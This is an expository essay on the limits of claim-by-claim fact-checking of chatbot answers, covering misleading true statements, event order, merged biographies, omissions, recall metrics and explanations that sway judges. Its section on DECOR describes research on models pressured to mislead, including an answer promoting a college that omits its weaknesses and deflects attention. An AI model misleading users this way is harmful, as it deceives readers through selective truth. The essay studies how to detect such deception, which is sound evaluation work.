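Whether that extra persuasion is a problem depends on why it happens. Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possible reasons, but they can't tell from their data which is right. Each claim might add a little weight to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. The first two are reasonable ways to respond to evidence, if the claims are true and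 the persuader hasn't picked only those that favour one side. In the third, the number of claims would impress people much as a confident tone does, whether or not the content deserves it.

The number of claims in an answer therefore reflects both substance and manner, as hedging does. An evaluator could adjust overall ratings for it, as Arena does for length, but that would also remove credit for being informative. A training reward that favours more claims could make a model more persuasive even if nobody intended that.

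People don't seem to filter out false claims themselves. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were. This is why checking the claims separately is valuable, but the result should include the number of accurate and inaccurate claims as well as the percentage.

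## Misleading accounts made of true statements

An answer can mislead even when every claim in it is accurate. Suppose a government minister approved a company's merger, and two years later the company hired the minister's daughter after an open competition. An answer could say, "The company hired the minister's daughter. The minister approved its merger." A verifier would find support for both claims, but many readers would conclude that the job was a bribe.

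The order of the sentences suggests that the daughter's job came first and led to the merger's approval. Reversing them wouldn't fully fix the answer, because putting the two facts side by side still suggests a connection. Emphasis can mislead too. If an answer spends five sentences on the job and half a sentence on the independent review that recommended the merger, readers will assume that the job matters more.

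### What a text implies

The philosopher H. P. Grice introduced the term "implicature" for meaning one thing by saying another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers, "I have to work." She means that she isn't going, but she doesn't say so. If she does have to work but knows that she is going to the party anyway, she has misled Alan without lying. A claim checker would confirm that she has to work and mark her answer as supported.

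Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to be truthful, relevant, orderly and as informative as the conversation requires. Readers of the merger answer would therefore assume that the daughter's job is relevant and that the events happened in the order given. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) has a similar example: "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers usually infer that the fight came first, and often that it contributed to the decision. If John made up his mind before the fight, the sentence is misleading, although both halves are true.

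Grice's implicature depends on what the speaker means, which is hard to establish for a language model. Chan and colleagues' definition suits claim checking better because it doesn't require knowing anyone's intentions. They call a text misleading if it is factually correct but conveys something false or unsupported. What it conveys includes whatever readers would typically infer from it.

### True events in a false order

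*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tests whether automatic methods notice when a text puts true events in the wrong order. Its benchmark, MontageLie, has 1,303 items, each based on a TV transcript or a literary text with an accurate summary. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new summary from the shuffled events, adding them one at a time as if each had happened after those already added.

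In the paper's illustration, Mike hit Amy, they broke up, and Amy then went to the movies with John. The false version puts the trip to the movies first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

Each item has four false versions, which differ in how many pairs of events they put in the wrong order. The "easy" versions reverse 80% to 90% of the pairs, and the "extreme" ones reverse 5% to 15%. In the example about Amy, two of the three pairs are reversed.

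Every method scores each summary. The results below are roughly the percentage of comparisons in which an accurate summary scores higher than a false one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would give 50.

| Method | What it judges | Easy | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (GPT-4o-mini) | Separate claims | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore | Separate sentences | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
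| GPT-4o-mini | The whole text | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore (GPT-4o-mini) | Claims and the order of events | 69.06 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore did no better than guessing. The same model did better when it read the whole text, but it still got more than a third of the comparisons wrong. Reading the whole text also exposes the model to the text's tone.

GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and the other language models in the test had at most 70 billion parameters. A 2026 model would probably do better at reading the whole text, though it's unclear by how much. But FActScore still couldn't distinguish the two versions, because even a perfect verifier would accept every event in both and give each 100%.

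The benchmark has some weaknesses. Two people, one an author of the paper, checked 200 of the false versions and found that nearly all of them changed the meaning while keeping the events intact. But they didn't test whether readers would draw false conclusions about causes. Some of the false versions may also state the wrong order outright, with a word such as "then", because GPT-4o-mini had to present each event as the next one. A good extractor could catch these ordinary false claims.

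### Adding order to the score

DoveScore is the repair that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates events from descriptions, such as "Amy is a beautiful girl", and checks each of them against the source. It then compares the order of the supported events in the text with their order in the source. The score is

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \cdot S_E \cdot S_O + (1 - \alpha) \cdot S_D$$

where $S_E$ is the share of events that the source supports, $S_D$ is the same share for descriptions, $S_O$ is the share of event pairs in the right order, and $\alpha$ is the share of all the facts that are events. If the false story about Amy also includes the description of her, it has three events and one description, all supported, but only one of the three pairs of events is in the right order. Its score is

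$$\tfrac{3}{4} \cdot 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 1 = 0.5$$

whereas factual precision would be 100%.

The paper's claim that DoveScore beats existing methods by over 8% refers to its 8.6-point lead over AlignScore, the best of the other methods that split the text. DoveScore leads GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text by only 1 point, and does slightly worse than it on the extreme versions. DoveScore's main advantage over whole-text reading is probably that it can identify which events are out of order.

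Like factual precision, DoveScore gives equal weight to everything it counts. A text with ten events has 45 pairs of events, so swapping two neighbouring events reverses one pair and leaves the order score at 98%. If those two events are the daughter's job and the merger approval, the swap alone creates the false impression.

A method that checks order also has to allow for flashbacks, where a text mentions an earlier event after a later one without misleading anyone. The sorting step has to work out when the text implies each event happened, and Zheng and colleagues single out this step as needing more research.

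DoveScore doesn't penalize many kinds of framing. "The mayor took office in May. Crime fell in June" has its events in the right order, so it loses no points, even if the mayor had nothing to do with the fall. Emphasis doesn't affect the score either, nor does omitting a fact that would change the reader's interpretation. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) provides a benchmark of news previews that can mislead by omission. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, adds cases of genuine material in the wrong context, such as a photograph from a different event or a quotation without its qualifying sentence.

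*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes scores of this kind as a list of atomic facts "with one added axis". That seems fair, but the added axis is still useful when the order of events matters, as in a medical history or legal case.

### One biography of two people

A text can also mislead about whom its claims describe. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). They gave language models five Wikipedia passages for each name, often covering more than one person, and asked for a biography.

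When asked about Dick Hanley, Llama-2-13b-chat wrote what looked like the biography of one man. But it combined the birth date of a swimmer born in 1936 with the death date of another Dick Hanley, from American football, who died in 1970. Wikipedia supports each claim as true of one man or the other, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

Rewriting each claim to make sense alone doesn't necessarily help, because "Dick Hanley died in 1970" already makes sense alone and is true of one of the men with that name. An extractor that adds context in brackets, as Claimify does, might expose the error if it wrote "Dick Hanley [the swimmer] died in 1970".

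The corrected metric, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader without background knowledge would think are about the same person. It then checks each group against only the Wikipedia page that best matches the whole group. If a biography makes six true claims about one man and four about another as if they were the same person, its FActScore is 100% but its D-FActScore is 60%. If the text makes it clear that there are two men, the claims about each man form a separate group and the D-FActScore stays at 100%.

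Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models, and Chiang and Lee also ran an automatic version on the same texts:

| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | FActScore, automatic | D-FActScore, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 95.3% | 86.4% |
| Tulu-2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 95.8% | 88.5% |

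In the human scores, the corrected metric reverses the ranking of Llama and Tulu. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which raised its FActScore, but it was worse than Tulu at distinguishing between people.

The automatic version of D-FActScore produces the same ranking as the human one but misses a lot of the mixing. For Llama, the gap between the two scores is 16.4 points with human annotators and only 8.9 with the automatic method. The flaw in FActScore doesn't depend on the model, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often chatbots make this mistake now, because the models tested are old and the researchers chose names that are easy to confuse.

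D-FActScore doesn't check other links between claims. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first. The false link is explicit here, so an extractor could keep "because" and let the verifier reject the claim, whereas the merger answer has no such word to keep.

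### Writing the implied message down

Defenders of claim checking could reasonably reply that an implied message can itself be written down as a claim. For example, a verifier with the dates could reject the claim "The minister approved the merger because the company hired the minister's daughter."

DoveScore and D-FActScore already do something like this. DoveScore tests the implied claim that the events happened in a certain order, and D-FActScore tests the implied claim that a set of facts concerns one person. Both can run automatically because each looks for one implication chosen in advance. A general method would have to work out what each text implies.

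Chan and colleagues propose such a method, which they call "claim expansion". A language model lists the conclusions that readers are likely to draw from a claim, including those that don't logically follow. The system then checks each conclusion and scores the original claim based on the share it can verify.

The main example starts from one verified fact, that tariffs for France will go up 10%. The claim under test is "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%." This is logically true because its first half is true. But readers will infer that tariffs for other countries might rise, which nothing supports. Claim expansion would list this inference, fail to verify it and lower the score.

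The position paper doesn't test the idea. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may invent inferences that are irrelevant or reflect prejudice against minority groups. They suggest giving less weight to inferences in which the model has low confidence, which would help only if its confidence tends to be lower for bad inferences.

The more basic difficulty is that a person or model has to decide what readers would infer, and there often isn't a single right answer. "Some athletes smoke" can imply that not all of them do, or that the speaker doesn't know whether all of them do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also explains that a speaker can cancel an implication. If Barb had added "But I might be able to leave early", she would no longer have implied that she would miss the party.

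In a long answer, the sentence that cancels an inference could be several paragraphs away from the one that suggests it. The model that lists the inferences therefore needs to read the whole answer, including the compliments and confident phrasing that claim extraction was supposed to remove. Its guesses about what readers would believe might then depend on the answer's manner. To some extent they should, because an assertive tone may lead readers to infer more.

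Scoring the inferences is also difficult. If a claim has nine harmless implications and one seriously false one, 90% of them pass, and listing more harmless ones would raise that share.

Claim expansion would also reject some reasonable inferences. From "It is possible that the Fed will raise interest rates", people naturally infer that it might not, although this doesn't follow in formal logic. Chan and colleagues use a similar example to argue against rejecting everything that logic doesn't support. But claim expansion verifies inferences with formal logic, so it seems likely to penalise the same statement.

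Causes are especially hard to verify. Even if the job had come before the approval, there might be no source showing whether it influenced the minister. The evaluator would then have to decide how much the unverified implication should count against the answer.

Better logic can't remove these difficulties. A conclusion is sound if it follows logically from true premises. In a review of 121 works, Kekatos and colleagues accept the argument that a sound claim can still mislead, because soundness depends on what sentences mean, while people can be misled by what they infer from them. They treat this as a limit on what formal methods can deliver. They also found no accepted test of whether splitting a claim preserves its truth, and point out that a split that preserves truth might still lose what the claim implied.

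The limit matters less for claims that imply little beyond their literal meaning. The survey cites VeriFin, which uses a program that solves logical constraints to check financial claims against filed data. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

### Starting from the facts instead of the answer

Another option is to split up the facts the model had, instead of its answer, and check how the answer treats each one. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) does this when the evaluator knows what information the model received. One model divides that information into single facts and weights each from 1 to 3, with 3 meaning decisive. A second model scores how far the answer omits each fact, distorts it, shifts attention away from it, or obscures it with vague wording.

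In one example, a model has to promote a college that has low enrolment and no partnerships with elite institutions. The model's answer never mentions the lack of partnerships, and it deflects from the low enrolment by emphasising mentorship. An order check would miss the omission and the deflection, and so would a precision score if the statements about mentorship were true.

Cai and colleagues tested DECOR on 600 answers from scenarios that pressure a model to mislead, and on 47 longer dialogues. It outperformed five simpler methods, including asking a model directly whether an answer was deceptive. It also worked with 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. These results suggest that a detailed audit can beat an overall judgment even with 2026 models. FActScore did worse than whole-text reading on MontageLie, but unlike FActScore, DECOR gives its auditor the whole answer when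 considering each fact.

However, none of DECOR's four scores covers the order of events. Its vagueness score also counts hedging as a possible form of manipulation, so an answer that is cautious for good reason might lose points.

The final index can also hide a serious fault, because it averages the four scores for each fact and then takes a weighted average over all the facts. Suppose an answer completely omits one decisive fact and handles four background facts perfectly. If the omission affects only one of the four scores, the index is

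$$\frac{3 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0}{3 + 4} \approx 0.11$$

on a scale where 1 is the most deceptive. An evaluator would need a low threshold to catch this.

For most questions people ask chatbots, nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts. Where a list exists, someone still has to decide which facts are decisive by judging what readers would conclude if they knew them.

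## Answers that are correct but incomplete

An answer can contain no false or misleading claims and still leave out what the reader most needed. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high factual precision but never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. It gives the date she became queen, names her parents, and explains that she was excluded from the succession when her father annulled his marriage to her mother. It then says that her half-brother Edward VI became king, and ends with Mary humiliated by her loss of legitimacy.

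Min and colleagues recommend publishing the average number of claims and the share of refusals alongside the score. Those figures are useful, but they wouldn't reveal this gap, because a biography of the same length could have included the explanation and left out something minor.

Claim checking can't find what an answer leaves out, even with a perfect verifier, because the list of claims to check comes from the answer. The verifier checks whether Mary was Henry VIII's daughter, but the act of Parliament that restored her to the succession in 1544 isn't on the list.

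To measure completeness, an evaluator needs another list, made from something other than the answer. If $F$ is a list of facts that a good answer should contain, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{number of facts in } F \text{ that the answer covers}}{\text{number of facts in } F}$$

### Splitting the answer or the reference

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested how much it matters which text a judge model splits. The judge received a question, a reference answer and an answer to grade, and had to label the answer "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported". Zhang compared four sets of instructions:

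- Split the answer into claims and check each one against the reference.
- Split the reference into claims and check whether the answer covers each one.
- Do both.
- Apply an overall rubric that includes correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, without listing claims.

The questions came from three datasets, with 200 questions from each and two answers per question. One answer was always an exact copy of the reference, which Zhang labelled "supported". The other depended on the dataset:

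- TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, and the other answer was false.
- ASQA has ambiguous questions with several correct answers, and the other answer contained only the first half of them.
- QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list, and the other answer was the first half of the list.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite used all four sets of instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used only the sets for answer splitting and the overall rubric.

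One ASQA question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. According to the reference, construction started on 28 July 1923, but work on the arch didn't begin until 26 October 1928. The partial answer gives only the 1923 date. When Opus 4.6 split this answer into claims, it labelled the answer "supported" because the date matched the reference. When it used the overall rubric or split the reference instead, it labelled the answer "partially supported" because the arch date was missing.

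These are the shares of ASQA answers that each judge labelled correctly:

| Judge | Split the answer | Overall rubric | Split both | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 80.3% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 75.5% | 86.8% |

A judge that called every answer "supported" would score 50%, so the two lowest scores are barely above that baseline. When splitting the answer, GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the partial answers and Gemini Flash Lite 12.5%. When splitting the reference, GPT-4.1 recognized 87% and Gemini Flash Lite 74.5%.

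The judges always saw the reference, so they had the information they needed. Part of the problem may be that the main instruction for splitting the answer never mentions completeness, so a judge could reasonably take "supported" to mean that every claim has support. Zhang tried a version that explicitly asks about completeness. On a sample of 50 answers, Opus 4.6 still scored 78%, compared with 88% to 94% for three wordings of the rubric. The sample is small, but the instruction's wording doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

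Splitting both texts did worse than splitting the reference alone. It's unclear why, though a long list of verified claims might make a judge more willing to accept the answer. Splitting both also used the most tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 71% to 74% more than the rubric, compared with 28% to 29% more for splitting the reference alone.

On QAMPARI, the rubric and the split reference both scored over 99%, so the extra work made almost no difference. Missing items are presumably easier to notice in a list than in a paragraph. Splitting the answer still did worst, at 93% to 98%.

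Splitting the answer did better than the rubric on TruthfulQA, reversing their order. It scored 96% to 98%, compared with 93% to 97% for the rubric, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the four judges. Splitting also used slightly fewer tokens. One false answer was that you have to drive on the right side of the road, while the reference answer was that it depends on the country. Opus 4.6 correctly labeled the false answer "unsupported" when splitting it, but "partially supported" when using the rubric.

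Splitting the reference also worked on TruthfulQA, at 96% to 99%, since an answer that contradicts the reference doesn't cover it either. But the judge doesn't have to check anything the answer adds to the reference, so it might well accept an otherwise perfect answer with a wrong date added. This is the method's most obvious weakness, and these datasets can't reveal it because none of their complete answers contains an added false claim.

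### How strict completeness should be

Splitting the reference did well partly because of how Zhang built the labels. The complete answers are exact copies of the reference, so they are easy to accept, and every set of instructions got at least 94% of them right. The partial ASQA answers deliberately leave out half of the reference's answers, and checking for each item in the reference is almost exactly the test needed to detect these omissions.

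Real answers are harder to judge. Zhang had two Claude models write 100 new answers to ASQA questions and labelled all of them "supported". Judges that split the reference agreed with that label for only 19% to 36% of the answers, compared with 30% to 74% for judges using the rubric. Nobody checked whether the answers were complete, so the judges may have been right to reject some of them.

Zhang also labelled 60 of the original answers by hand, using a looser standard closer to factual correctness. The table shows how many of the 60 each judge got right, first by the original labels and then by the new ones.

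| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 53 → 54 | 49 → 54 | 48 → 55 |
| Overall rubric | 55 → 52 | 50 → 53 | 50 → 53 |
| Split the reference | 59 → 50 | 56 → 51 | 55 → 52 |

The order reversed for all three judges. The two sets of labels differ on just nine answers, all partial ASQA answers that Zhang now considered supported. The sample contained ten partial ASQA answers, so Zhang rejected almost all of their original labels.

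Some of these changes are easy to defend. One answer correctly gives 6 December 1865 as the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment. The original label was "partial" because the reference also covers the amendment's passage through Congress, which wasn't part of the question. Other cases are less clear. For a question about a Japanese hotel that the same family has run for 1,300 years, the reference names two hotels and the answer only one.

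One person's labels for 60 answers can't establish which method people would prefer, especially since answer splitting beat the rubric by only one or two answers. Zhang may also have seen the judges' verdicts before labelling. But the reversal shows that the best method depends on what the evaluator means by a good answer. The evaluator should split the reference if the question is which medicines are unsafe to combine with a certain drug, because an omission could be dangerous. Splitting the answer is enough for a question about when the states ratified an amendment, since splitting the reference would penalize a short, correct reply.

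### Missing facts in medical notes

Evidence from a more realistic task also supports listing what the source contains. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied the notes that AI scribes write from conversations between doctors and patients. They paired accurate notes with copies with one error each. In 298 pairs the copy omitted a fact from the conversation, and in 202 it added or altered something.

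Judge models of eight designs were tested on reading the conversation and scoring the note. A judge that guessed would give the flawed note the lower score about 50% of the time. The judges did so 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was a changed or added detail, but only 50% to 63% of the time when something was missing. Rewording the instructions, taking votes from several runs and optimizing the prompt automatically didn't make the judges usable for finding omissions.

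What helped was making the model list the facts in the conversation and then look for each one in the note. A pipeline that checked the facts separately flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the accurate ones. A single prompt that carried out the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Even the better method therefore missed nearly two thirds of the flawed notes. (The test may be slightly too harsh, because about a fifth of the "omissions" left a full restatement of the fact elsewhere in the note.)

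A likely reason is that an omission leaves no text for the model to examine. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best model scored 71% on a measure that combines precision and recall. When the task was instead to find lines inserted into poems, all three models tested scored about 99.5%. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved the scores a lot, but an evaluator who could do that would already know where the gaps were. Those models are old, but the results from the medical notes suggest that the weakness persists.

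### When there is no reference answer

Most questions people ask chatbots don't come with a transcript or a reference answer. The simplest solution is F1@K, which sets how many supported claims count as enough. But explaining the causes of the First World War takes more claims than giving the opening date of a canal, so a single target can't suit both. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) also object that a target doesn't identify which facts are missing.

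Another option is to build the reference list from several answers. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1,096 questions. For 649, four language models each wrote an answer, and the researchers pooled the claims that passed a web check. For the other 447, which came from Reddit forums such as r/askscience, they extracted the facts from upvoted human answers.

One question was why English isn't the official language of the United States. (An executive order made it official in March 2025.) A model replied that English is widely spoken but has no official status at the federal level, without giving a reason. The reply's precision was 100% and its recall was 34%.

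A model's recall depended heavily on who had written the list:

| Model | Contributed to the model-written lists | Recall on model-written lists | Recall on human-written lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 77.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 68.4% | 13.8% |
| Mistral 123B | No | 67.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | No | 64.1% | 16.3% |

Liu and colleagues warn that the scores of models that contributed to the lists may be too high, but the gap is nearly as large for models that didn't contribute, so this can't explain most of it. Differences between the questions could account for some of the gap, though the models' precision was only slightly lower on the Reddit questions. Language models probably choose similar facts to mention, so recall against a list written by models may measure how much an answer resembles other models' answers. The human lists have the opposite problem. They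 include whatever several enthusiastic experts chose to add, so a recall of 17% doesn't mean that an answer left out 83% of what the reader needed.

Facts can also come from retrieved documents, with extra weight for the important ones. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, have a judge model rate each fact for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. If $w_i$ is the combined weight of fact $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer covers it and 0 otherwise, then

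$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a list of facts about Mary I has eight minor facts weighted 0.25 each and two essential ones weighted 1 each. A biography that omits only one essential fact, her return to the succession, covers nine of the ten, so its ordinary recall is 90%, but its weighted recall is 75%.

Jafari and colleagues found that models were better at covering the few most important facts than at covering the whole list. They also conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall, but on one of their three sets of questions, half of the models had higher recall than precision.

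The absolute scores also look unreliable. GPT-4o-mini's precision was only 13% on biographies of 183 people, whereas human checkers gave ChatGPT 58% on biographies of the same people in 2023. It seems more likely that the retrieved documents were too thin to confirm most of what GPT-4o-mini wrote than that the newer model was so much worse. The documents yielded only about 11 facts per person, and such a short list is also a poor guide to what a biography should contain.

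An evaluator with good documents still has to compare them with the answer. Dejl and colleagues tested three ways to do this and checked 50 results from each by hand. Splitting all the texts into claims and comparing the claims in pairs gave a fully correct result 48% of the time. Turning the texts into questions and comparing the answers raised this to 66%. The simplest method, giving one model all the texts and asking it to list the covered and missing facts, was right 88% of the time.

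This result need not conflict with the poor performance of simple judges on medical notes, because the simple method here still requires a list of the source's facts. That makes it closer to splitting the reference than to giving an overall score. Its accuracy varied more with the choice of model than the question-based method's did. All three methods also inherit the faults of the source documents. If a source contains misinformation, an answer loses points for leaving it out.

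### Asking experts what an answer needs

The remaining option is to have experts list what a complete answer requires. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics that experts wrote or approved for 11 professional tasks, such as summarizing a legal case or writing a clinical note. The rubric for legal summaries has 26 items, including the cause of action and the remedy sought, and took more than 10 hours of expert work. Evaluators can reuse it for every case, but they also need a human-written summary of each case to supply the correct details.

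The best model scored 26.8% on a combination of precision and recall, although models wrote something for over 67% of the required items. Checking only whether an answer mentions the remedy would have made the models look much better than they were. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, but answers still need to be checked for content as well as topic.

Expert references can also have gaps. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets against the original conversations. Every note had at least one significant discrepancy, and the two datasets averaged about 11 and 7 per note. In the one dataset they broke down by type, missing facts were the most common problem. The audit was stricter than ordinary medical practice, since a good note can leave out some of what a patient says. Even so, an evaluator who treated these notes as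 complete would penalize an AI for including facts that the clinician had missed.

Rubrics can also allow for questions with more than one good answer. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, researchers at Meta use checks such as "mention at least 2" of seven suitable dishes. By Zhang's original standard, an answer that named only two of the seven would be partial. Under the Meta check, it meets the essential requirement, and naming more dishes can earn further credit. Other checks cover the order of steps, and each check has one of three levels of importance. The researchers found that 98% of their 1,813 questions needed something more flexible than a list of separate, compulsory facts.

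Their scoring measures completeness and, in part, precision. Within each level, a check that the answer meets adds 1 point, a missing fact adds nothing, and a contradiction subtracts 2 points and counts as two checks in the total. An answer that meets seven of ten checks and misses the other three scores 70%. If it contradicts those three instead, it scores (7 − 6) / (7 + 6), or about 8%. But a false claim about something the rubric doesn't mention doesn't lower the score, so an evaluator would still need to check the answer's own claims.

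Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 58.7% on questions about photographs and 73.7% when the question named the object in the photo. On the photo questions, its answers left out what 29.2% of the checks required and contradicted 4.1%. Strong models seem to leave out required information much more often than they get it wrong, at least on this kind of question.

Gemini's first place calls for some caution because the same model drafted the questions and rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 gave almost identical scores as judge, so Gemini doesn't seem to favour its own answers when grading. But it could still have an advantage from having helped decide what a complete answer contains. Human annotators revised the rubrics over two rounds, but they started from Gemini's draft and would probably find it easier to spot a wrong fact in it than a missing one.

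## Explanations that hide or reveal a wrong answer

An answer can state true facts, leave nothing important out, and still draw a conclusion that the facts don't support. For example:

> Every planet in the solar system orbits the Sun. Neptune orbits the Sun. Therefore, Neptune is a planet.

All three statements are true, but the third doesn't follow from the other two, because comets and asteroids also orbit the Sun. The mistake is easier to see if Halley's Comet takes Neptune's place:

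| Claim | Neptune | Halley's Comet |
|---|---|---|
| Every planet in the solar system orbits the Sun. | Supported | Supported |
| It orbits the Sun. | Supported | Supported |
| It is a planet. | Supported | Not supported |

The argument is equally bad in both cases, but its factual precision is 100% for Neptune and 67% for the comet. Claim checking detects bad reasoning only when the reasoning leads to a conclusion that the source doesn't support. This limit matters most for advice, such as which of two treatments to choose, because there may be no source that settles the conclusion and the reader must rely mostly on the reasoning.

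Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, call a step in an argument grounded if it agrees with the information given, and valid if it follows from the earlier steps. Their example is the false statement that Einstein died in 1965, which is ungrounded if the source gives the year as 1955, and invalid if the earlier steps say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76. Correct answers can also rest on invalid reasoning. In a test on olympiad-level mathematics that they cite, up to 51.8% of correct answers did.

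One way to repair claim checking is to write down the argument's unstated premises and check those too. A verifier would reject "Everything that orbits the Sun is a planet", for example. But someone has to identify the missing premise, which raises the same difficulties as listing what a text implies. A program can check arithmetic or a formal proof step by step, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends explicit checks of this kind over judging whether the reasoning sounds plausible. Most answers about medicine or history can't be checked this way.

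### Evidence that only accompanies a claim

Verifiers can make a similar mistake when they cite evidence for a verdict. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, distinguish evidence that merely accompanies a claim from evidence that licenses it, meaning the claim follows from the evidence. They take the idea from Stephen Toulmin's work on argument. In one of their examples, a system correctly labels a claim as supported, but the passage it cites gives a different date.

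Often the cited passage is on the right topic and mentions the right names without supporting the claim. The problem is subtler when different documents each support one part of a claim. Suppose the claim is that a minister met an ambassador in Paris in May. According to one document, the minister was in Paris in May. According to another, the two met, but in Rome. Each part of the claim has some support, but the evidence doesn't show that they met in Paris in May.

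Dey and Collomosse measure the problem by using a separate model, trained to judge entailment, to check whether the passage cited for each "supported" verdict entails the claim. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave the right verdict 67.4% of the time, but only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts passed this check.

The 29.7% is probably too low, because the test is strict. On two datasets with human-annotated evidence, it passed only 59% to 79% of the verdicts that should have passed, depending on the method that produced them, and 6% to 8% of those that should have failed. If the same rates applied here, the true share would be roughly 33% to 43%, and most of the system's "supported" verdicts would still lack adequate evidence.

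Splitting a claim makes it easier to see which part lacks support, but it can also lose the connection between the parts. When the researchers divided claims into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how, accuracy fell by as much as 27.6 percentage points. Rechecking the extracted evidence against the whole claim recovered about half of the lost accuracy. The fixed slots seem to have caused most of the loss, because ordinary claim extraction did much better, raising accuracy from 88.7% to 93.3% with the model that had lost 27.6 points. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better with either method.

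### Whether an explanation helps a reader catch errors

People who use chatbots often have to judge an answer from the explanation that comes with it. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measure whether the explanation helps them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Raters judge each answer without its explanation and with it. The first judgment sorts the answers into four groups:

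| | Judged correctly without the explanation | Judged incorrectly without the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Rater accepted it | Rater rejected it |
| Wrong answer | Rater rejected it | Rater accepted it |

If $a_1$ to $a_4$ are the shares of correct judgments in the four groups once raters see the explanation, the balanced score is their mean:

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4}{4}$$

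The balance matters because most models are right most of the time. If a model gets 90% of questions right, a rater who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time but catches no errors. On the balanced measure, this rater scores 1 on both groups of right answers and 0 on both groups of wrong ones, for an overall score of 0.5. A rater who ignores the explanation and repeats the first judgment also scores 0.5. An explanation raises the score above 0.5 only if it helps raters correct mistaken judgments without leading them to reverse too many correct ones.

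In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), fourteen judge models assessed answers to questions about images, with and without a plausible explanation. The explanations made the judges about 13 percentage points less likely to reject wrong answers and about 11 points less likely to reject right ones. These effects largely cancelled out in overall accuracy, which fell by less than 2 points, so an accuracy figure alone can hide how much explanations sway judges.

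Zhu and colleagues also ran a small human study with 19 university students and 40 competition-level mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without explanations and eight with them. Their accuracy was 0.836 without explanations and 0.809 with them.

With about 150 judgments in each condition, this is a difference of about four judgments, which could easily be chance. The study is evidence against a large benefit for these students, but a benefit or a loss of several points is still possible. The students also weren't typical readers, because they had to qualify by passing a test that involved finding errors in explained answers, so they were already good at it.

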